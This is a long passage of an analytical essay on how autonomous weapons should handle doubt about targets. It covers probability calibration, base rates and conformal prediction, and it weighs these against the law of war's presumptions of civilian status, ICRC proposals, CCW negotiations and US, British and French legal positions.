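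*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes methods that jointly train the part of a system that answers and the part that declines to answer. The resulting rule need not be a simple threshold. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) recounts other research on how to choose among several experts and how to train models that complement their abilities. All these methods require records of how people judged the same cases and what the truth turned out to be, and such records are likely to be scarce for attacks on warships.

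### Why an accuracy figure is not a probability

The formulas use the probability that a particular boat is hostile, but weapons tests usually measure how often the system recognises each type of object. Converting those rates into that probability requires the base rate, the proportion of real targets among the objects the system encounters.

The hypothetical drone in Charles Trumbull's Lieber Institute article illustrates how much the base rate matters. If it encounters 100 armoured vehicles and 100 school buses, it recognises 99 of the armoured vehicles but mistakes 10 of the buses for them, so about 91 percent of its armoured-vehicle identifications are correct. The table repeats the calculation for areas with more buses.

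| School buses per armoured vehicle | Correct alarms per 100 armoured vehicles | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |

The drone and its test results are the same in every row. For an alarm alone to meet a threshold of 0.90, the drone would have to operate where there were no more than 1.1 buses for each armoured vehicle.

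Elkan proved a formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes, which is simplest in terms of odds. Suppose developers trained system A on equal numbers of hostile and harmless boats, and its scores are accurate for that mix. A score of 0.93 means odds of about 13.3 to 1 that a boat is hostile. In a strait where one boat in 20 is hostile, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the correction divides 13.3 by 19. The result is odds of 0.7 to 1, or a probability of about 0.41, which is far below the threshold that the original score comfortably cleared.

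Someone, probably an intelligence officer with limited evidence, has to supply the figure of one in 20. If the true figure is one in five, the corrected probability is 0.77. The formula also assumes that only the proportions have changed, and that hostile boats in the strait still look like those in the training data. That assumption would be false if an opponent disguised attack boats as fishing boats.

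### Measuring and correcting calibration

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only if the probabilities are correct. Testers can check the probabilities with a reliability diagram. They take labelled examples that the system has not trained on, sort them into bins by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share the system classified correctly. If the 200 boats in one bin have an average score of 0.95 for being hostile and 160 of them are hostile, the gap is 15 percentage points. The diagram plots the share correct against confidence, so a perfectly calibrated system follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average gap across the bins, weighted by the number of examples in each.

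*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the neural networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but much worse calibrated. On a standard test with 100 kinds of image, a five-layer network of a 1998 design had an expected calibration error of 4.85 percent. A 110-layer network made fewer mistakes, but its calibration error was 16.53 percent. This is partly because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training penalty by becoming more confident, so it learns to be overconfident.

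Their most effective remedy was temperature scaling, which *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls arguably the most common calibration method. A classifier produces raw scores and then converts them into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, the temperature, before that conversion. Developers choose the temperature that best fits labelled examples held out from training. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.53 to 1.26 percent. A method with thousands of adjustable numbers fitted the quirks of the held-out examples and raised the error to 25.49 percent.

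Temperature scaling never changes which label comes first, so it doesn't affect accuracy, as Guo and colleagues note. It may still change how a weapon with a threshold behaves. At a temperature of 1.5, the scores of 0.93, 0.70 and 0.95 for the fast boat become 0.85, 0.64 and 0.88. "Hostile" is still the likelier label in every case, but the two scores that were above 0.90 are now below it.

A system can have a low average calibration error and still make the wrong decisions at the threshold. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, restated here with boats. Of 100 boats, 75 are hostile and score 0.74, while 25 are harmless and score 0.76. If the threshold is 0.75, the system fires on all of the harmless boats and none of the hostile ones. Yet moving each score by 0.01, to 0.75, would make the forecasts perfectly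 calibrated. A reliability diagram with 15 equal bins, the number Guo and colleagues used, would put all 100 boats in one bin with an average score of 0.745 and a hostile share of 0.75, so the forecasts would look almost perfectly calibrated.

Rossellini and colleagues also show that nobody can reliably estimate the true expected calibration error from a limited sample when scores vary continuously. Their alternative measure is the largest gap, across all ranges of scores, between the predicted and actual numbers of hits, as a share of all cases. In the boat example, the scores predict that 19 of the 25 boats above the threshold are hostile, but none are. They prove that when this measure is small, no other rule of the form "fire above some score" would do much better.

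Isotonic regression, one correction method, replaces the scores with a rising step function fitted to the observed frequencies. Rossellini and colleagues can bound its error on their measure. For Platt scaling, a two-parameter relative of temperature scaling, they found a case where the error persists even with unlimited data. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) pursues a stronger measure that would limit the harm of miscalibration for any decision-maker, including one whose rule isn't a simple threshold.

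High thresholds also require many test cases. With d at 1, the system fires without asking only when the chance that a boat is harmless is below one in 90. To be 95 percent confident that its error rate on such boats is that low, testers would need to see it classify about 270 of them in a row without a mistake. All these methods assume that the test examples resemble the cases that arise in use, and calibration often gets worse when they do not.

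### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction attaches an error rate to any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a common form in which developers set aside labelled examples for calibration. Suppose they have 99 boats whose identity they know. For each boat, they record the classifier's error, for instance as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label. They sort these 99 errors and, for a 90 percent guarantee, take the 90th smallest as the cutoff, because 0.90 × (99 + 1) is 90. Say this cutoff is 0.80.

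For a new boat, the system lists every label whose error would be 0.80 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.20. With a score of 0.93, the list contains only "hostile". With a score of 0.70, it contains both "hostile" and "harmless", and the system could then ask a human. If the new boat comes from the same mix as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The error therefore falls in the first 90 places at least 90 percent of the time, and whenever it does, the list is guaranteed to include the true label.

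This argument assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the boats, including the new one, would not change the probabilities. A change in an opponent's tactics or a move to different waters breaks this assumption. Stricter guarantees also need more data. A 99 percent guarantee requires at least 99 calibration examples, and with fewer the list has to include every label. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same ranking argument to decide when a monitoring system should raise an alert, given a miss rate the user chose in advance.

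The 90 percent is an average over all boats, so the error rate can still be very high among the boats the system would fire on. Suppose a ship meets 1,000 boats, of which 50 are hostile. The guarantee allows 100 wrong lists. The system could list only "hostile" for all 50 hostile boats and for 100 harmless ones, and still meet the guarantee. If it fires whenever the list contains only "hostile", two-thirds of its targets are harmless.

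*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) offers a guarantee closer to what a commander would want. Its method controls the expected proportion of wrong choices among the cases a system selects, and Jin and Candès applied it to shortlisting job applicants and candidate drugs. This method too depends on a form of exchangeability, and it treats every wrong choice as equally bad, although a mistaken strike on a crowded ferry is far worse than one on an empty boat.

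Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that people sometimes misread the average guarantee as a statement about the case in front of them. No method can give such a guarantee for each case without further assumptions about the data. A list also omits the probability of each label on it. Hullman and colleagues cite research showing that such lists suit decision-makers who want to limit the worst outcome. With F at 90 and M at 10, an officer with that aim would hold fire whenever both labels appeared, whether the probability of "hostile" was 0.25 or 0.75.

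Some versions adjust the cutoff as recent mistakes are discovered, which could help when conditions change. A weapon may never get that feedback, because if it sinks a boat, people may never find out what the boat was doing.

### Who sets the losses

Engineers can estimate p and test how often a system errs, but they cannot measure F or M in the same way. F includes the deaths of people who posed no threat and the risk that a mistaken attack starts a wider conflict. M includes the loss of the ship and the deaths of its crew. Putting both on one scale means deciding how much danger sailors and strangers should each bear to protect the other. Hu describes the costs as a source of subjectivity even in ordinary classification.

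Trumbull addresses the Lieber Institute article partly to "the officials who set weapons' performance parameters". The law limits the numbers they can choose. A government might value its ships so highly that the formula gives a threshold of 0.50, but it cannot lawfully use that threshold if the law requires more certainty.

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues argue in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that "a mere calculus is insufficient" for deciding how much risk from these weapons is tolerable. They do propose a ratio, whose numerator is the seriousness of a weapon's interference with a principle such as distinction, multiplied by the weight of that principle. The denominator is the equivalent product for the military interest in using the weapon. They assign no values because states have reached no consensus and the figures could look arbitrary. A navy whose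 weapon fires at 0.90 can't leave the ratio open, because that threshold already commits it to nine to one, whether or not anyone has discussed it.

Blanchard and colleagues want a forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to settle the question, and they admit that it is hard to say who belongs to the relevant community. Fishermen in a foreign strait would bear much of the loss in F but have no vote in the country that chooses F. Blanchard and colleagues also recommend that regulators treat a low estimate of the chance of hitting the wrong target as a higher one if the evidence behind it is weak.

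Allies may choose different ratios for defensible reasons. A state that considers a false engagement nine times as bad as a missed threat has a threshold of 0.90, while a partner that considers it 19 times as bad has a threshold of 0.95. Given the same well-calibrated probability of 0.93, the first state's system fires and the second's holds. Better sensors might move the probability out of the gap between the two thresholds, but neither state can use them to determine which ratio is right.

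## The view that doubt must stop an attack

A threshold of 0.90 allows a system to fire on a boat that has one chance in ten of being harmless. Supporters of restraint object to weighing that chance against the danger to the ship. They argue that attackers who are unsure whether a target is civilian must hold fire, and that the law of war already requires this. Their main legal support is in three articles of Additional Protocol I.

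### The treaty rules and their scope

Under Article 50(1), a person whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as places of worship, houses and schools. If attackers doubt whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, they must presume that it is not.

Article 57(2) requires attackers to verify their targets as far as feasible. Once it becomes "apparent" that a target is not a military objective, they must cancel or suspend the attack. The ICRC explains "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations.

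Article 49 limits all these rules to warfare that may affect civilians or civilian objects on land, and to attacks from the sea or air against targets on land. They largely do not cover a warship firing at a fast boat in open water, although Article 57(4) still requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses at sea and in the air. Supporters of restraint therefore have to rely mainly on customary law and the law of naval warfare in such a case.

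Customary law may be less strict. The ICRC describes the general requirement in cases of doubt as assessing whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack", and it attributes the presumption of civilian status to the Protocol. The difference matters for a coalition that includes the United States, which is not a party to the Protocol.

The articles also apply at different degrees of doubt. Suppose a loitering munition has classified a delivery truck as an enemy supply vehicle with a score of 0.93, and the score falls to 0.60 as the munition approaches. The duty to cancel may not apply, because it has not become "apparent" that the truck is civilian. The presumption in Article 52(3) does apply, because delivery trucks normally serve civilian purposes and this one's use is in doubt. If programmers based the restraint default on the cancellation rule alone, the strike would go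 ahead.

### Why the ICRC wants people to resolve doubt before launch

In its October 2025 position paper, editorially updated that December, the ICRC argues that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a human is certain to be able to assess the attack. It draws a parallel with landmines, for which several rules on attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine. The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree about when an attack begins.

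If the ICRC is right, a commander cannot meet the duty to ensure beforehand that every possible strike is lawful just by using a machine that holds fire when its score is low. Activating a weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack, even if the software has a high threshold for firing.

The ICRC also doubts that any threshold can replace the judgement the law requires. It says that assessments of whether a person is protected "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae or numerical values". A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal profit keeps their protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as they are taking part in hostilities. A camera might record the same movements in both cases. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may also look to a sensor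 much like one about to raise it. The ICRC accepts that people find these cases difficult too.

Circumstances can also change after launch. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry troops to the front is a lawful target only while it serves that purpose, so the ICRC holds that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions alone. This is a problem for Devitt's advance control directives unless someone can still monitor the weapon and stop it. Commanders also cannot use a weapon's speed as an excuse, because the duty to take precautions may require them to choose a slower weapon if it would let a person step in and spare civilians.

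The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict or that target people. The treaty would restrict the rest to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and to places without civilians. It would also limit how long they operate, over what area and how many targets they engage. A person would have to be able to supervise and deactivate them as far as feasible, and where that is not feasible, the weapons would need an effective means of destroying or neutralising themselves. A 1907 treaty set a precedent for this last requirement by requiring naval contact mines to become harmless after the user lost control of them.

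Limits on where a weapon operates can reduce mistakes more than a better classifier can. In an area with equal numbers of armoured vehicles and school buses, Trumbull's hypothetical drone is right about 91 percent of the time when it reports an armoured vehicle. Halving its error rate on buses would raise that to about 95 percent. Sending the unimproved drone to an area with one bus for every 100 armoured vehicles would raise it to 99.9 percent.

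Under these proposals, an autonomous weapon could not engage the fast boat whether its score was 0.93 or 0.99, because the boat could be a military objective only through its use. A person would have to decide. The ship's close-in gun could still fire automatically at incoming missiles, which are military objectives by nature. The ICRC's approach puts a ship at greater risk if it detects the boat late and has only 10 seconds for a human decision, because the limit on targets has no exception for such emergencies.

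### Moral reasons for a machine to wait

The legal paper leaves ethics aside, but the ICRC has elsewhere raised ethical concerns about "substituting human decisions about life and death" with machine processes. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". Both objections are to machines selecting targets at all, so they would apply even if the machine were never wrong. The case for restraint in doubt needs reasons based on the possibility of error.

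One such reason is that nobody can undo a wrongful killing, whereas a system that holds fire can still shoot ten seconds later, perhaps with better information. This is a strong argument for waiting while the boat is far away and another look might settle what it is. It is much weaker when the boat is about to reach the ship, because the deaths of the ship's crew would be just as permanent. Supporters can reply that sailors have weapons, armour and training for such risks, while fishermen have none of these and never agreed to take part.

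A machine also risks no life of its own by waiting. A soldier at a checkpoint who delays firing at an approaching car may die, and people excuse some mistaken shots for that reason. The owner of an uncrewed patrol boat that waits too long may lose only the boat. This lowers M, the loss from a missed threat, in the threshold formula. If F stays at 90 and M falls from 10 to 1, the threshold rises from 0.90 to about 0.989. The argument supports a strict restraint default only where the machine has nobody to protect, which excludes a gun that protects a crewed ship or an uncrewed boat guarding a convoy.

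One faulty setting can also repeat across a whole fleet. Suppose 100 crewed boats each meet a harmless vessel of an unfamiliar type, and each crew independently has a 2 percent chance of firing on it. The expected number of mistaken attacks is two, and 100 is practically impossible. Now suppose the boats are uncrewed and all run the same software, with a 2 percent chance that the software always mistakes this type of vessel for a threat. The expected number is still two, but the actual number will be either none or 100.

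That difference justifies halting the whole fleet after the first suspected mistake, and testing shared settings more thoroughly than a single crew's judgement. It is a weaker reason to make every boat hold fire more often, because a shared fault can also make 100 boats ignore the same real attack. Supporters of restraint can answer that commanders may have time to take over boats that are wrongly holding fire, but cannot recall shots. Whether commanders would have time depends on the speed of the attack.

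### How much doubt, and about what

Neither presumption specifies how much doubt triggers it. If any doubt were enough, no autonomous weapon could lawfully fire at anything that might be civilian, because sensors never provide certainty. The ICRC's phrase "sufficient indicators" suggests that it does not require certainty, and British and American readings of the rule give commanders even more discretion. But programmers need a numerical threshold in place of "sufficient", and the ICRC rejects the idea that a number can capture the judgement.

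Defenders of the ICRC's position can reply that this is a reason to keep the decision with people, not to weaken the presumption. That reply is consistent, but it depends on people sensibly applying a threshold they can't state. Someone who approves an attack has also accepted some level of doubt, even if nobody wrote it down.

The presumption about objects in Article 52(3) covers only those that are normally civilian, so it does not apply to a tank, or to a hill that enemy troops may be about to occupy. It also concerns doubt about how an object is being used rather than what it is. It applies directly when attackers know that a building is a school but suspect that it houses a command post. The wording fits less well when a thermal camera cannot tell whether a shape is a school bus or an armoured vehicle, because nobody has yet established that the object is normally civilian.

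Supporters have two answers to this gap. The first is that the duty to verify in Article 57(2) covers doubt about identity, though only as far as verification is feasible. The second is that Article 50(1) protects anyone inside the vehicle whose civilian status is in doubt. On the second answer, the system should still hold fire on the unidentified shape because people may be inside, but this reason would not apply to an empty vehicle.

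These rules give friendly forces almost no protection. The presumptions cover civilians and civilian objects, and an allied soldier or tank is neither. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence "against the adversary", so the treaty's drafters were not dealing with friendly fire. The ICRC's paper does not discuss it either. A system could classify a vehicle as a tank with 99 percent confidence, leaving no doubt about its military character, without any indication of whose tank it is.

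A default that responds only to possible civilian status would let that system fire. Defenders can correctly reply that armed forces already have every reason to protect their own side, through rules of engagement and identification signals. But the legal case for restraint then does not itself supply a rule against friendly fire. Designers who want one must require separate scores for "hostile" and "military", and the system must hold fire if either is too low.

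### Governments after the 2026 review conference

Governments have been discussing new rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 states parties and works by consensus. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the parties asked a group of governmental experts in 2023 to formulate elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair developed these elements in a "rolling text".

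The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has no provision on doubt about a target. It does address deactivation and several of the ICRC's other concerns, mostly as measures that states "should" take.

| Subject | ICRC's proposal | Draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Military objectives by nature only, and never people | Should be restricted to "military objects" |
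| Duration, area and number of engagements | Binding limits | Should be limited so that users can anticipate and control the effects |
| Civilians nearby | Use only where none are present | Limits should minimise the likelihood of harm |
| Stopping the weapon | Human intervention as far as feasible, otherwise self-destruction or neutralisation | Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction |

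Because of the "and/or", a munition that nobody can recall would satisfy the measure on deactivation if it destroyed itself at the end of its mission. Until then, it could keep striking targets despite doubt about them. Even a working off switch stops an attack only if someone notices the doubt and uses the switch.

The chair told a United Nations preparatory committee that the experts had adopted a later text by consensus on 4 September 2026. In a machine-generated transcript of the 3 September meeting, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair goes through the latest changes, none of which concerned doubt. One change removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, covered manufacturing. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but were still willing to work with the text. Australia called the draft a firm basis for consensus, while Britain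 welcomed its balance and said it was still studying the changes. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing law.

The adopted report could also affect what counts as a weapon in a coalition. It describes an autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas an earlier draft required the components to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that the new wording could cover a changing network in which one node detects a target, another validates it and a third fires. If so, an ally's radar might count as part of an autonomous weapon system and therefore need a legal review.

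Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations. Support for international controls looked broad, with 163 countries voting for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

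The CCW's Seventh Review Conference nevertheless ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law governs the technology. The experts will instead work on an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the final night. At about 2 a.m., the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

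Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 supporters midway through the conference, though Jurist says the figure includes states that were only open to negotiating. The experts could still add a rule on doubt over the next two years, but any of the 128 parties could block it.

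## The view that the certainty required depends on the stakes

The treaty presumptions leave open how much doubt stops an attack, and some military lawyers argue that no single threshold could suit every situation. They accept that forces must verify their targets and may not attack people they believe to be civilians. But they would sometimes let a ship fire on a boat with a score of 0.70, if waiting were dangerous enough, and at other times require it to hold fire at 0.93.

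### Thresholds that people set for each situation

In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then international lawyers at the US Naval War College, applied this idea to autonomous weapons. They were answering a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on them.

This view starts from a test for human attackers. Some doubt is normal in war, so doubt alone does not trigger the presumption in Article 50(1). Doubt bars an attack when it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same or similar circumstances. Such an attacker would consider the information reasonably available, the danger to friendly forces, the military value of the target, and the chance of attacking it later.

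For a machine, the test becomes whether a reasonable human attacker with all the system's information would fire. If not, the system should hold fire.

Schmitt and Thurnher sketch how engineers might build this. Software would assign values to sensor data and estimate how likely the target is to be lawful. A figure small enough to be a child would lower the estimate sharply, while a figure firing a weapon would raise it. People would then set the doubt threshold. If it is fixed, a commander may use the weapon only where that setting is reasonable, perhaps in heavy fighting but not in a quiet district. If it is adjustable, staff could raise it before launch, or remotely after a report that displaced civilians had entered the area. Schmitt and Thurnher also foresee systems that adjust their own thresholds under rules people wrote beforehand, accepting more doubt about vehicles moving towards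 friendly forces than about those moving away.

On this account, only people make the legal judgement, first when they choose the machine's threshold and again when a commander sends the weapon into a particular place. Schmitt and Thurnher compare the programmed limits to rules of engagement and expect armed forces to set them high because no human is in the loop. They add that a commander can order an uncrewed machine to hold fire until someone shoots at it, which removes much of the doubt.

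Their example of approaching vehicles also shows how a self-adjusting threshold can go wrong, because refugees drive towards friendly forces too. Suppose a robot at a checkpoint gives a car a score of 0.84 against a threshold of 0.90, and the car then turns towards the checkpoint. The software raises the score to 0.87 because attackers approach checkpoints, and lowers the threshold to 0.85 because an attack would now do more damage, so the robot is allowed to fire. Each adjustment is defensible, since a direct approach can make an attack both more likely and more dangerous. But if the driver is only looking for safety, the software has misread the turn, and that one mistake has both raised the score and lowered the threshold.

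Settings also go out of date. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the decision to use a weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon runs on old instructions. For example, people in the target area may have changed their daily routines since analysts studied them. Underwater vehicles and weapons facing heavy jamming are the hardest to update, so their commanders will probably make the last adjustment at launch.

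### How the United States changed its rule on doubt

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, its main legal guidance for American forces, at first rejected any presumption of civilian status. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post by the West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, quotes the earlier text. According to that text, customary law contained no such presumption and did not prohibit acting on the available information in doubtful cases. Commanders still could not attack on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". The Pentagon argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage fighters to hide among civilians.

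The armed services did not all follow that approach. A 2019 handbook for the Army and Marine Corps told troops to treat people and objects as civilian when in doubt, as a matter of practice rather than law. According to Lawfare, the Army's legal deskbook stated that the United States did not apply the presumption to objects as a matter of law.

The Pentagon reversed its position on 31 July 2023, and commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. But they may attack "even if they have some doubt", provided they act in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and meet their other duties to reduce harm to civilians. What is reasonable may depend on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces, and the expected military advantage. Caroline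 Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, wrote in Articles of War's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance".

The revision may change less for a machine than the word "presumption" suggests. Both versions forbid an attack on a delivery truck if the system has no information about it. If the system estimates a 0.70 chance that the truck is carrying enemy ammunition, both leave the decision to someone's judgement of the circumstances.

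Nasu and Watts object that the new presumption applies from the outset, whereas the Protocol's rules apply only once there is doubt. They ask whether a soldier may aim or measure the range before overcoming the presumption. Another post in the series, Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, criticizes the Pentagon for not specifying the "quantum of information" needed to overcome it. Its second part traces the practice in the 2019 handbook to a "COIN hangover", meaning habits American forces acquired in counterinsurgency campaigns. The worry about hesitation applies mainly to people, because software can aim and measure while it holds fire. The lack of a specified threshold is a bigger problem for machines, because they need it as a number.

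In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a separate post in the same Articles of War series, Schmitt welcomes the change. He argues that no single level of certainty applies to every attack, and that a more valuable target justifies more uncertainty. He adds that attackers should discount that value if they are unsure that the weapon will destroy the target, or that destroying it will have the desired effect. He also quotes ICRC guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, in which the required certainty depends partly on urgency and on the harm a mistake would cause, although the ICRC opposes reducing the judgement to a number.

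Schmitt's rule fits the formula F/(F + M), where F is the loss from a false engagement and M is the loss from a missed threat, if M changes with the target. If F stays at 90, a supply truck might keep the M of 10 and the threshold of 0.90. A vehicle that may be a rocket launcher about to fire on a convoy might have an M of 30, which lowers the threshold to 0.75. If destroying the launcher has only an even chance of saving the convoy, because a second one may be nearby, M falls to 15 and the threshold rises to about 0.86.

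At a threshold of 0.75, the system can fire on a vehicle that has a one in four chance of being harmless. The Manual sets no numerical minimum, though Schmitt had earlier come close to suggesting one. In 2016 he, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman urged the Pentagon to recognise a presumption of civilian status, at least where most of the evidence pointed that way or the officer was not "fairly confident" that the target was lawful. That would put the minimum above 0.50.

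### The British and French statements

Britain and France are parties to Additional Protocol I, but both qualified the rule on doubtful persons when they joined. Under the British statement, reproduced in ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998), the rule applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available. The rule also does not override the commander's duty, in conformity with the rest of the Protocol, to protect troops or preserve the military situation.

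France joined the Protocol in 2001. Its statement, in ICRC's *Statement at the Diplomatic Conference*, has a similar exception for the safety of troops and their military position but does not mention substantial doubt. France also declared that the Protocol would not prevent it from exercising its right of self-defence under the United Nations Charter.

Both countries also made statements on Article 52, but these concern when an area of land can be a military objective and how the article relates to collateral damage. They do not qualify the presumption about objects that normally serve civilian purposes.

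| | Doubt about a person | Doubt about a normally civilian object |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Consider the person a civilian | Presume that it has no military use |
| British statement | Applies only to substantial doubt, and does not override troop safety or the military situation | No qualification |
| French statement | Does not require decisions incompatible with troop safety or military position | No qualification |
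| US Manual since July 2023 | Presume protection unless information indicates otherwise, but some doubt is acceptable | Same rule as for a person |

These statements therefore support a sliding standard more clearly for people than for objects. The drafting history also supports this distinction. Nasu and Watts report that negotiators tried and failed to exclude objects in the "contact zone", where opposing forces meet, from the presumption in Article 52(3). But Nasu and Watts doubt that troops can apply the presumption there, and note that under Norway's military manual, doubt is weighed against the consequences of not attacking.

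The exceptions for troop safety are a weak basis for a permissive threshold on an uncrewed boat with no friendly forces nearby. Its owner would have to argue that losing the boat would damage the wider military position. Britain also considers that the duty to cancel an attack binds only people with the authority and "practical possibility" to do so. Once a munition is out of contact, there may be no such person, which strengthens the ICRC's case for resolving doubt before launch.

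### Pressure on commanders to lower the standard

Supporters of a fixed standard expect a variable one to drift downwards. In an emergency, a captain can see the danger to the ship and will have to answer for a dead crew. The people on the other boat are strangers, and nobody on the bridge represents them. If the captain overestimates M or underestimates F, the formula produces a threshold that is too low but looks carefully calculated.

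Officials may also fail to learn how much harm a mistake did. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) reports that the US military has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes cuts to key civilian-protection staff, the scrapping of a records database, and the development of an AI assistant to speed up the work. According to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026), American forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the Pentagon gutted its civilian-harm programme, and the reaction may lead to the programme's partial restoration.

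None of these reports concerns doubt thresholds, and the timing of the deaths does not prove that the cuts caused them. But anyone who sets a threshold according to the stakes needs a realistic estimate of F. That estimate will tend to be too low if nobody records the victims of earlier mistakes.

Defenders of a sliding standard can answer that Schmitt and Thurnher want people to set most thresholds before launch, away from immediate danger. A further safeguard could draw on American practice on collateral damage, in which planners estimate the likely harm to civilians and a higher estimate requires approval from a higher level of command. A navy could similarly let a captain raise a threshold freely but lower it only with a senior commander's approval. A captain under attack has no time to seek that approval, so the senior commander would need to authorise any emergency settings in advance.

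A fixed threshold does not remove the pressure either, because a government that finds 0.90 inconvenient can replace it with 0.80. But a change to the fixed figure is made openly and applies to everyone, whereas a captain's private estimate of the stakes can shift without anyone noticing.

### Whether distinction applies to weapons or attacks

Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that the principle of distinction mainly governs attacks (*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, *Texas National Security Review*, December 2025). A rifle or a bomb cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the person using it must do so. Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that machines cannot reliably make this distinction, but Wood says this misreads the principle.

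Wood would not ban an anti-tank weapon just because it sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for tanks. A commander has to consider whether such vehicles are likely to be in the area, whether another weapon would do less harm, and whether the expected harm is excessive.

Wood tests this reasoning with a hypothetical attack on an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians work inside, and Wood assumes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians it mistook for fighters, for example by taking a cleaner's broom for a rifle. Wood concludes that if the bomb is lawful, the drone is too, and that the commander must choose the drone because it would kill fewer civilians.

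One objection is that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the drone selects them as targets. Wood replies that the drone only executes a process, and that the commander is attacking the command centre in either case. Wood thus treats the whole mission as one attack, which begins when the commander deploys the drone. The ICRC also holds that the attack begins when the weapon is activated, but it requires every strike the weapon might make to be lawful. On that view, a commander who expects the drone to shoot a cleaner cannot justify the shot by saying that the command centre was the target.

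The comparison with a bomb also does not settle where to set the drone's threshold. Wood relies on the duty to minimise civilian harm, and that duty would require raising the threshold if doing so would spare two cleaners without letting any soldiers escape.

Wood is much closer to the supporters of restraint when fighters wear no uniform. In such conflicts, forces often have to withhold fire from a person whose status is in doubt until that person commits a violent act or otherwise joins the fighting. Some forms of participation, such as acting as a lookout, are hard to detect. Wood notes that a conservative targeting program would treat people who participate in these ways as civilians until it had conclusive evidence.

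### When holding fire is the greater danger

The case for acting despite doubt is strongest when a ship is under missile attack. An anti-ship missile 25 km away and flying at 300 metres per second will arrive in 83 seconds. Suppose the ship needs 10 seconds to confirm the track and must launch its own interceptor at least 20 seconds before impact. That leaves 53 seconds to decide. If ten missiles arrive together and an officer takes 10 seconds to approve each shot, the ship can engage only five. The other five reach its last defences because the officer runs out of time to consider them.

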